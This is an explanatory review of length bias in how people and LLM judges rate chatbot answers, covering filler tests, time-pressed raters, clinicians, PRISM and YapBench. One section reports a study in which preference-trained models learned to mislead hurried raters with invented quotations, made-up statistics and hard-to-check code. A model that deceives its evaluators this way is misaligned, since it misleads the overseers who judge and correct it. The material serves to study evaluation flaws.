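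The paper's headline figure of roughly 40% disagreement between models and people is an average over length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness but far less often for lists, so the average is a poor guide to how often they disagreed about length.

Their sample pair also shows how hard it is to lengthen an answer without adding content. The short answer says in ten words that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word version names jogging and cycling as suitable exercise, recommends at least 30 minutes a day, attributes stronger muscles to resistance training, and links lower stress to the hormone cortisol. Someone who wants to start exercising could use several of these details.

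The longer version is also badly written. It uses "muscular fortification" to mean stronger muscles, and says people "may experience" benefits that the short version states outright. A reader who chose the short answer might have disliked this prose rather than the extra length. A reward model that chose the long one might have scored it higher for its specific advice, its technical vocabulary or its length. This pair can't show which of these features caused either choice, even though the gap between models and people is real.

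Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models to prefer answers that raters had chosen over GPT-4o's lengthened versions of answers that raters had rejected. Training on length alone reduced the models' preference for longer versions by about 15 percentage points. Their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance, so it isn't clear that they got better at predicting which longer answers people liked.

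### Filler on one side, missing content on the other

A judge that rejects filler may mark down all long answers, even those that need to be long. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, therefore tested five LLM judges on two kinds of pair. For 50 filler pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer with detail and elaboration meant to add no new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. For 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer at the end of a sentence, from about 485 words to 182, so the longer answer was more complete.

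The bias score for filler pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It runs from −1 to 1, and ties count for neither side. For a judge that never calls a tie, a score of 0.40 means it picked the longer answer 70% of the time. The last column gives the share of truncated pairs in which the judge, given the basic prompt, picked the complete answer.

| Judge | Filler bias, basic prompt | Filler bias, step-by-step reasoning | Filler bias, reasoning and rubric | Picked the complete answer |
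|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The paper's text gives Claude's filler bias of −0.12 alongside a truncation accuracy of 0.96, but its detailed results list that accuracy under the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the basic prompt, Claude picked the complete answer every time.

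Under the basic prompt, Claude and GPT-4o came close to judging as one would want, preferring answers with more content and giving no credit for extra words alone. Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded both extra content and extra words. Claude's score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means that it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, so it may have had no real preference for brevity.

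The truncated pairs can't detect length bias on their own, as Soumik points out, because a judge who looked only at length would also choose the complete answer. They can rule out a judge who ignores completeness or always prefers the shorter answer. They are also easy to judge, since an answer missing 60% of its text is obviously incomplete. A judge could notice that and still miss the omission of a single warning, like the one about carbon monoxide in Cahyono's generator example.

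When asked to reason before deciding, GPT-4o went from neutral to clearly favouring answers lengthened with filler, and Claude lost its small preference for shorter ones. But reasoning also raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% of comparisons to 65.2%, and adding a rubric raised it to 69.5%. With reasoning alone, the share of ties in Claude's verdicts there fell from 24% to 4%. A judge pushed to find a difference between two nearly equal answers may settle on the extra detail in the longer one, which could explain the shift towards length. Higher agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge has stopped rewarding filler.

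The filler pairs are seriously flawed because 16 of the 50 expansions came out shorter than the answers they were meant to expand. Soumik kept these pairs and scored whichever answer had more words as the longer one. This measures a preference for length, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer is the original, which may contain facts that the rewrite dropped. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote every pair and was one of the judges. It didn't show the strongest preference for its own expansions, but another model's filler might have produced different scores.

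Soumik's formatting tests show that an answer's appearance can affect judges separately from its length. He gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold text, showing each pair in both orders. On the same −1 to 1 scale, the preference for the formatted version was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people judging 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Claude gave no credit for plain-prose filler, but it might still favour a padded answer if the padding came with headings and bullet points.

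### Making a worse answer longer

In other tests from 2026, researchers lengthen the worse of two answers, much as Yang and colleagues did with the legal answers they showed to lawyers. Preferring the longer answer is then a clearer mistake than when both have equal content, provided the rewriting hasn't improved it.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to lengthen the worse answer and make the better one less wordy, then measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

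| Judge | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% |
| Auto-J-13B, a model trained to judge answers | 73.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model | 22.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, its successor | 15.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of the 18 judges tested and Auto-J the highest. General-purpose models usually did better than models trained to write judgements. The older Skywork model is one of the four reward models Bharadwaj and colleagues used, so its successor's lower rate suggests that better preference data can reduce the problem. Some of these losses have nothing to do with length, since a judge may reverse its verdict on a close pair after any rewrite, and Gemini may have cut something useful from the better answer.

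Zhou and colleagues' check on their pairs may also have made the test too easy. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice, which left 291 of 500 pairs. The check makes sense because it removes cases where the added words really did improve the worse answer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test, so it may also have rejected pairs in which the worse answer was still worse but its filler was unusually convincing.

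Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, found that added length had a large effect on two small, older judges. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better one is known, and had another model lengthen the worse answer to about twice its original size. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5% and Mistral 7B's from 34.7% to 65.7%, both above the 50% expected from random guessing.

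Lai and colleagues then cut the lengthened answers back to about their original size. The error rates fell to 24.6% for Llama and 29.9% for Mistral, so the new wording in the part that remained hadn't misled the judges. This doesn't prove that length alone misled them, because cutting the end of an answer also removes what it said. It can also leave the answer visibly unfinished, which gives a judge another reason to reject it.

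Judges that look at pictures as well as text can have the same weakness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested such judges with an answer and a wordier version that had the same meaning. Some strongly favoured the wordier one, and as a group the judges were swayed more by extra words than by the order of the answers.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the most reassuring result for newer models. It tested 21 LLM judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and on MT-Bench every judge had a verbosity bias below 0.011, with 17 below 0.005. Taken at face value, these scores mean that strong judges have nearly stopped rewarding length. However, the study used only one set of judging instructions and, following Dubois and colleagues, a measure based on the difference in length between two answers. The paper warns against assuming that the result holds for other tasks or instructions. Soumik's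 results support this caution, since GPT-4o looked neutral under one prompt but clearly favoured longer answers under another.

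## How limited time and partial reading affect judgements of long answers

The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, who usually preferred the shorter version of an answer, had only a few pairs to judge. Raters who produce preference data have more reason to hurry. This could produce length bias even among people who dislike padding when they notice it:

1. A longer answer takes longer to check.
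2. A rater with a fixed amount of time therefore checks a smaller share of it.
3. The rater judges the rest by how thorough it looks.
4. Longer answers look more thorough, so they win more often than their content deserves.

Some invented numbers show how much the first two steps can do without the others. Suppose a rater has time to check 150 words and accepts an answer unless she finds an error. If an answer has $\ell$ words and *k* errors in random places, the share she checks, *s*, and her chance of accepting the answer are roughly:

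$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{150}{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad P(\text{accept}) \approx (1-s)^k$$

| Words | Errors | Share checked | Chance of accepting the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 300 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 600 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 600 | 4 | 25% | 32% |

A single error is easy to miss in a long answer. But if an answer has one error for every 150 words, the chance that a hurried rater accepts it never exceeds about 37%, however long it is. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's longer biographies had more errors, so a hurried rater would have had more chances to find one. A time limit therefore helps a long answer most when it is nearly all correct but wrong in one important place, like the bread answer that ends by recommending boiling water.

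A rater may accept a long answer because she missed an error in it, but to prefer it to a correct short answer, she must also give it credit for text she hasn't checked.

### How long checking takes

Raters need more time to read longer answers, and checking facts takes longer than judging style. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters read each answer, then scored its presentation (including style, clarity and tone), and then its substance (including accuracy and completeness). Scoring substance generally took longer than scoring presentation, even though raters had already spent time with the answer. The first reading also took longer than scoring presentation for every system except an early InstructGPT model, whose answers were often shorter.

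Raters needed some of the extra time because the form required them to point out specific problems whenever they gave a low score. Still, a rater who is short of time can judge an answer's style well before she knows whether it is accurate.

People also read selectively when nobody is hurrying them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true, with no time limit. One group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each claim, about 1,880 words, and averaged 2.5 minutes per claim. Reading everything in that time would have required more than 740 words a minute, about three times the usual pace. Another group saw a short explanation by ChatGPT and took about one minute per claim.

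Skimming the paragraphs worked quite well. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim and 74% for people who saw ChatGPT's explanation. Someone who wants to know how many spacecraft have visited Neptune can safely skip a paragraph about its magnetic field. Skipping is riskier for a rater looking for errors, because any paragraph could contain one.

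When ChatGPT's short explanation was wrong, people who read it judged only 35% of claims correctly. On the same claims, people with no evidence got 49% right, and people who read the longer Wikipedia paragraphs got 54%. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't notice anything that slowed them down. A short, confident explanation can therefore mislead people even when they have as much time as they want.

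### Which words raters skip

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how raters read the answers they compare. They blurred the text, so raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them, and recorded where the mouse went and how long it stayed there. The researchers recruited 300 people online, and each compared ten pairs of answers from Anthropic's early helpfulness data.

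Raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, or roughly 16% and 11% of the average answer length of about 136 words. A stricter measure counts a word only if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and by that measure raters covered 55% of the words. De Langis and colleagues didn't expect a figure near 100%, since readers barely pause on words like "the", so it is hard to say how much text went unread.

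Raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in answers they rejected. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often make up their minds partway through. If so, errors and useful warnings are least likely to affect the rating when they come in the last paragraph.

The other results fit the proposed mechanism less well. Raters skipped more of the losing answers than of the winning ones, the opposite of what one might expect if unread text helped answers win. They also went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases, and to the one they rejected in 25%. A rater may stop reading an answer because she already thinks it is worse, which is a sensible way to save time. Pairs of raters who agreed had covered almost the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57%), although two raters can agree and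 both be wrong.

The study also provides little evidence about very long answers, because the researchers left out the longest tenth of the examples and no answer had more than 338 words. The method itself may have encouraged skipping, since some people in a pilot complained that reading with the mouse slowed them down.

The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had far more to read. In a quarter of their original comparisons, the extra words in the longer answer alone would have taken about four minutes or more to read at 250 words a minute. That is roughly twice the lawyers' median time for a whole comparison, so unless they spent much longer on these pairs than on the others, many of them can't have read both answers in full.

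### Why longer explanations seem more trustworthy

Partial reading leads to length bias only if raters give long answers the benefit of the doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, varied the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

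The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence in it. The researchers also varied the stated confidence, so that every length appeared with each confidence level.

People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The Bayes factor for long explanations compared with short ones was 25, meaning that the results were 25 times as likely under the hypothesis that long explanations raised confidence more as under the hypothesis that there was no difference. The Bayes factor for short explanations compared with none was over 100.

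The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% could easily be chance. If people had used the extra reasons to check the answers, they should have become better at spotting the wrong ones.

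Most participants, however, didn't know enough to check the model's reasons, however long the explanation was. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same as the model's. A physicist might have used a longer explanation of a collision between two carts to find the mistake in it. The experiment shows that length raises trust among people who can't check an answer. The same may be true of experts who don't have time to check. The experiment measured confidence in single answers, so it doesn't show how often the same people would have chosen the longer of two answers.

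Raters also give more weight to errors when asked to look for them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment in which one group of annotators scored only the overall quality of answers, while another also checked them for a list of specific errors. The second group's overall scores correlated more strongly with the errors. Raters who are asked only to pick the better answer may therefore miss some errors, or notice them but ignore them.

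The annotators also reported more factual errors in both short and long answers than in medium-length ones. Long answers can be expected to contain more errors because they make more claims. The short answers may have been less accurate, or their statements may have looked more doubtful without supporting detail.

Automatic judges have no deadline, but detail can mislead them too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an informativeness bias in models that judge answers to questions about pictures. A judge with this bias favours the answer with more explanation, facts or examples, even when it is wrong. In one case, a user asked for the name of a park, which the picture didn't show. The judge chose an answer that invented a name and claimed it was carved on a bench, although the same model, when asked directly, correctly answered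 that the name was unknown.

In one set of comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 59 percentage points less often when people preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 41 points. After Zou and colleagues made the answers equal in length, the gaps were still 45 and 34 points, so an answer can evidently look thorough without being longer. They treat people's choices as correct, so they can't tell whether people share the models' bias toward answers that seem more informative.

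### Wrong answers under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study of hurried raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tested whether preference training makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people that it is right. They compared answers before and after PPO training on two kinds of task.

In the reading task, 35 screened participants hired online had three minutes per question. Each saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The gold label came from three to five people who had answered the same question with no time limit. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The gold label for this task came from a full set of tests, 34 on average.

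The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. In all three cases, raters approved the model's answers more often after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The table gives the percentage-point rise in approval, the share of all verdicts that disagreed with the gold label, and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct.

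| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, the raters' verdicts after the model was trained were less accurate than random guesses, even though the raters made an effort. In the reading task, they earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes for both models. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

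These results don't isolate the effect of time or length. Raters had the same time limit for both models, so the limit alone can't explain why they did worse with the trained model's answers. The researchers didn't vary the length of the answers, and their appendix gives no average lengths, so the trained model's answers may have been longer, shorter or about the same.

The raters' main difficulty seems to have been checking an argument against the passage in three minutes, rather than the length of the argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so even a one-sentence argument would have been hard to check. Raters often had to decide whether to trust a quotation without finding it, and the trained model was better at inventing convincing ones. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about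 academic publishing with made-up figures attributed to named economists, and a rater replied that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

Some of the training data, the judgements of similar arguments, came from people who could take as long as they liked. Training on these judgements still raised the false positive rate by 24.1 points, about as much as training on Arena votes did (23.5 points). Giving raters more time may therefore not be enough to prevent a chatbot from learning to persuade them.

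The programming task shows more clearly how a model can be trained to exploit partial checking. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the full set. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's program for the same problem before this training passed 58.3%, and it was clearly laid out, with a mistake that was easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs tended to have more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts, which made them harder to check regardless of length.

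Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models using the gold labels. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead people because of the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

A later re-examination casts doubt on the training results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the version on the ICLR Blogposts site, they say they don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

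The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary preference training does. This criticism applies less to the figures from before training, because those answers came from models that hadn't yet gone through the disputed stage. Even before training, raters with a time limit and a financial incentive to be right accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. Preference data could therefore contain many errors even if training doesn't make the problem worse.

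### Experiments that vary time or length

More time improves people's judgement in at least one setting. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time for a critical-thinking task were better at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance than those with too little. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but time accounted for only about 6% of the variation in overall scores that the experiment's other factors did not explain.

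Access to a chatbot removed some of the benefit. Among people with enough time, those who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The researchers think people relied on the chatbot instead of paying attention to how credible their sources were. However, they were testing critical thinking with a chatbot's help, and participants did not have to choose between long and short answers.

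In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants saw chatbot answers of different lengths to 15 questions and judged whether each was correct. They generally accepted the chatbot's answers. The researchers controlled only the length, and longer answers took more time and effort to read, so any effect of length could have come from the text itself or from the work of reading it. They suggest that future studies limit people's time or record how long they spend on each answer.

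An experiment could vary both reading time and answer length by giving some raters one minute and others unlimited time to judge short and long answers with known errors. If time pressure causes the bias, more time should help raters a lot with the long answers and very little with the short ones. In the invented example at the start of this section, giving the rater time to check 600 words instead of 150 would cut her chance of accepting the long answer with one error from 75% to zero, but wouldn't change her verdict on the 100-word answer. If raters still preferred the longer answers with unlimited time, time pressure couldn't be the whole cause.

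### Clinicians choosing between medical answers

Expertise might protect raters from this bias, since experts can recognise an error without looking it up. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers to medical questions without knowing which of 13 models had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically significant problem.

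The answers clinicians chose were consistently longer than the ones they rejected. Elhassan and colleagues plot the difference but don't state its size in the text. They also compared how often short and long answers failed. To measure how closely a model's popularity with clinicians followed its accuracy and harmlessness scores, they used correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
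|---|---|---|
| Failed on accuracy | 24.1% | 49.6% |
| Failed on harmlessness | 22.6% | 49.7% |
| Correlation of preference with accuracy | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of preference with harmlessness | 0.25 | −0.14 |

Clinicians tended to prefer the more accurate models when answers were short, but their preferences had no relation to accuracy when answers were long. We would expect this if people check long answers less thoroughly. But the correlations compare only about a dozen models, which didn't all answer the same questions. Harder questions may also have drawn longer answers, and they can make preferences less reliable at any length. The clinicians gave failing scores to about half of the long answers, so they did notice many problems in them.

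Some models faced harder questions than others, so the paper's comparison of whole models is not a good guide to which are safer. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the next most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also appears to support the paper's title. One of the paper's charts gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and safety failures across models, but the figures in its main table give a correlation close to zero.

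The clinicians look much better when their choices are examined individually. In the 5,168 comparisons with detailed scores, they chose an answer they had rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and one they had rated more harmful 4.0% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues stress that the chosen answer was no better on accuracy in 39.0% of cases and no better on harmlessness in 46.0%, but most of those cases were ties, so the clinicians had no difference to act on. When they did rate one answer more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time, and when they rated one less harmful, they chose it about 93% of the time.

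The researchers also report that three "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.59 versus 0.55 on a scale of fit from 0 to 1). But completeness affects the substance of medical advice, as the missing warning about carbon monoxide in Cahyono's generator example shows. The 0.59 also combines all three features, so it doesn't measure how much length contributed on its own.

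The close match between clinicians' scores and their choices may also arise because the same person gave both. A clinician who missed a wrong dose in the last paragraph of a long answer would probably have rated the answer accurate and also chosen it. The comparison would then be counted as one where preference and safety agreed. To find such cases, a second clinician would have to check every sentence with no time limit and without knowing which answer the first had chosen.

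## When people stop preferring longer answers

On average, Arena voters, lawyers and clinicians prefer the longer of two answers, but that average can obscure three different patterns. The preference may saturate, meaning that people prefer longer answers up to some length and then stop caring. It may reverse, so that people prefer the shorter answer beyond some length or in a particular situation. People may also differ, with some preferring longer answers and others preferring shorter ones.

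Researchers often summarize the effect of length with one coefficient, the slope of a straight line through the ratings. A straight line can't show ratings leveling off or falling once answers reach a certain length, and a single line for everybody can't show that some people prefer longer answers while others prefer shorter ones. In this invented example, people give scores out of 100 to answers of four lengths.

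| Pattern | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady preference | 50 | 54 | 58 | 62 |
| Saturation | 50 | 58 | 62 | 62 |
| Reversal | 50 | 58 | 68 | 60 |
| Divided audience, half who like length | 44 | 56 | 68 | 80 |
| Divided audience, half who like brevity | 56 | 52 | 48 | 44 |

With equal numbers of ratings at each length, the best-fitting straight line rises by 4 points per doubling of length for the steady preference, saturation, the reversal and the divided audience as a whole. But a chatbot choosing between 200 and 400 words should write 400 if the preference is steady, write 200 if it reverses, and find out who is asking if the audience is divided.

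Plotting the average rating at each length would show whether ratings level off or fall as answers get longer. It wouldn't show whether readers are divided, because two groups with different length preferences can produce the same averages as one group with a steady preference. To detect that division, researchers need several ratings from each person.

### What people rewarded in PRISM

PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023 that has several ratings from most of its participants. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the ratings that 1,396 people in 35 countries gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers fitted this formula to each rating *s*:

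$$s = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \varepsilon$$

Each conversation has its own constant α, so the formula compares an answer only with other answers the same person saw to the same prompt. The *x* terms are twelve measured features of the text, including length, and each β is the weight on one of them. The term μ accounts for some models being better overall, π accounts for where the answer appeared on the screen, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

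Length had the largest weight of the twelve. A one-standard-deviation increase in log word count went with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still got higher ratings, with a weight of 1.84, so differences between strong and weak models can't fully explain the effect of length.

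The weight also depended on what people asked. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. Long prompts may contain questions with more parts, which would make a longer answer more complete. Participants tended to describe the answer they had chosen as more "factual and informative" when it was longer than its rivals. The density of numbers and names in the answer had almost no association with that description. Either the longer answers contained more information or their length made them look informative, and the ratings don't show which.

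We can learn little about long answers from these results, because the median answer in PRISM had only 57 words. A cap on length also cut 12.9% of the answers off mid-sentence. Someone who prefers 80 words to 40 may not prefer 800 to 400. Even with longer answers, the formula couldn't have shown where people stop preferring more words. It uses the logarithm of length, so going from 30 words to 60 raises the predicted rating as much as going from 300 to 600. Each extra word adds less than the one before, but the predicted rating never stops rising.

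After each conversation, participants could write feedback in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback for explicit requests about length. They counted 24% of participants as asking at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% as asking at least once for shorter ones. The answers were short, so it isn't surprising that more people wanted extra detail. The search probably missed about four in five of the requests a human reader would have recognised, and roughly a quarter of its matches were wrong, so the true shares may be quite different.

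These requests nevertheless predicted how people rated later answers. The researchers scored each person by taking the share of their earlier conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracting the share with a request for longer ones. Scores range from −1 for someone who always asked for longer answers to 1 for someone who always asked for shorter ones. Each additional point predicted a weight on length that was 3.50 rating points lower. If someone who had never asked for either had about the average weight of 5.56, the estimates would be roughly as follows.

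| Requests in earlier conversations | Estimated weight on length |
|---|---|
| Longer answers every time | 9.1 |
| None | 5.6 |
| Shorter answers half the time | 3.8 |
| Shorter answers every time | 2.1 |

By this estimate, even people who had always asked for shorter answers would rate longer ones somewhat higher. When the researchers counted requests from all of a person's other conversations, including later ones, the effect was 6.16 points, which would put the weight on length for such people slightly below zero. People who ask for brevity therefore reward length less, but it isn't clear that they penalize it.

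The ratings also let us estimate how common such people are. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would tend to rate longer answers lower. The weight also varied between conversations, with the same standard deviation. With both kinds of variation included, the shorter answer would have the advantage in about one in six conversations.

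These rough figures depend on the shape of the curve, and a method that makes fewer assumptions couldn't rule out that everyone had the same weight. It also isn't possible to tell which people prefer brevity. Participants had a median of six conversations, and estimates of a person's weight from one half of their conversations hardly correlated with estimates from the other half. The researchers' simulations show that the correlation would be this weak even if people really did differ.

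### How preference changes with the gap in length

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how far people and LLM judges agree about answers in many languages, sorts pairs of answers by their difference in word count and reports how often the longer one won. Both people and LLMs slightly preferred the longer answer, people slightly more so. The preference grew with the gap in length at first, then weakened once the gap passed 100 words.

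This is the closest the human data comes to a turning point, but it covers only a narrow range of lengths. No answer could exceed 300 words, and the researchers suspect that the longest ones contained gibberish, since models at the time wrote poorly in many languages. People may have stopped favouring longer answers because the text got worse. The preference also weakened rather than reversed. In a reversal, the shorter answer would win more than half the time.

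The difference in length between two answers also doesn't show how long either one is. A 100-word gap could separate answers of 50 and 150 words, where the extra text may supply a missing cause, or answers of 200 and 300 words, where it may repeat one. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study responded about equally to small and very large gaps, which would fit saturation, but the answers in that study were far longer than those in *PARIKSHA*. The two studies don't suggest a common length at which people stop preferring longer answers.

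Even when people prefer longer answers on average, they often choose the shorter one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, drew 3,200 pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of answers that people had ranked. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs, shorter in 1,083 (about a third), and within ten words of the other in 223. The rankings don't include people's reasons.

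How much people prefer longer answers also depends on the kind of question. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes between chatbots that search the web. Its length coefficient was 0.334 over all votes and 0.156 for factual lookups, so people still leaned towards longer answers on lookups, but less strongly. If these coefficients measure length in standard deviations, as Chatbot Arena's seem to, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 58% of votes overall and 54% on lookups. Answers to lookups were already much shorter, averaging 168 words compared with 393 for requests for analysis, so people cared less about extra length where there was less to explain.

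*SciArena* (2025), where people vote on answers to questions about scientific literature, reports a similarly low coefficient of 0.141. Its developers, who put every answer into a standard format with citations, interpret the low figure as a sign of less length bias. They may be right, but the site's voters and questions also differ from those of the other arenas, and either difference could lower the coefficient.

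### An experiment with delivery instead of length

The cleanest test for a turning point would give chatbot users answers of randomly chosen lengths to their own questions. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), by the same three researchers who reanalysed PRISM, instead studied random variation in how answers appeared on the screen during ordinary use of compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. When a visitor's opening prompt matched one that a model had already answered, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored answer almost at once.

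The researchers found 265 texts that had appeared both gradually and all at once. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the same texts less complete and more superficial when they appeared all at once. So when voters call an answer complete, they may be reporting an impression that has little to do with its content. That is a reason to be cautious when people describe longer answers as more informative, as they did in PRISM.

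Longer answers take more time to appear, but data from compar:IA suggest that this visible effort doesn't win votes. When a provider's servers were busy, some answers took longer than usual for their length. Those answers didn't win detectably more often, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for a doubling of the wait.

Each doubling of the time for the first exchange made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, an effect the votes didn't measure. If long answers cause similar delays, they may discourage some people from continuing even while winning comparisons. The researchers didn't vary length, so this remains a guess.

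### Questions that need one line

Some questions have such short answers that almost any extra text is optional. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a test called YapBench from 304 prompts of this sort. It has 126 factual questions with a single answer, 118 requests for one line of code, and 60 inputs too unclear to answer, such as "help" or a row of dots. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply they considered correct, clear and sufficient. A chatbot's score is the number of characters by which it exceeds that reply:

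$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\ L - B)$$

Here *L* is the length of the chatbot's answer and *B* is the length of the minimal one. The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters, so an answer of 100 characters scores 87. Each model's overall figure is the average of its median scores in the three groups.

Of the 76 models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had the least excess text, with an average of about 23 characters. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, had the ninth-lowest average, at about 87. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only the planet's name, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also gave its diameter and mass. Newer models tended to have more excess text, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

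A model's habits could also differ sharply between kinds of prompt. Grok 4 Fast added a median of 1.5 characters to answers that called for one line of code and 153.5 to answers about simple facts. A fixed deduction for length would not show a developer that only the factual answers need fixing.

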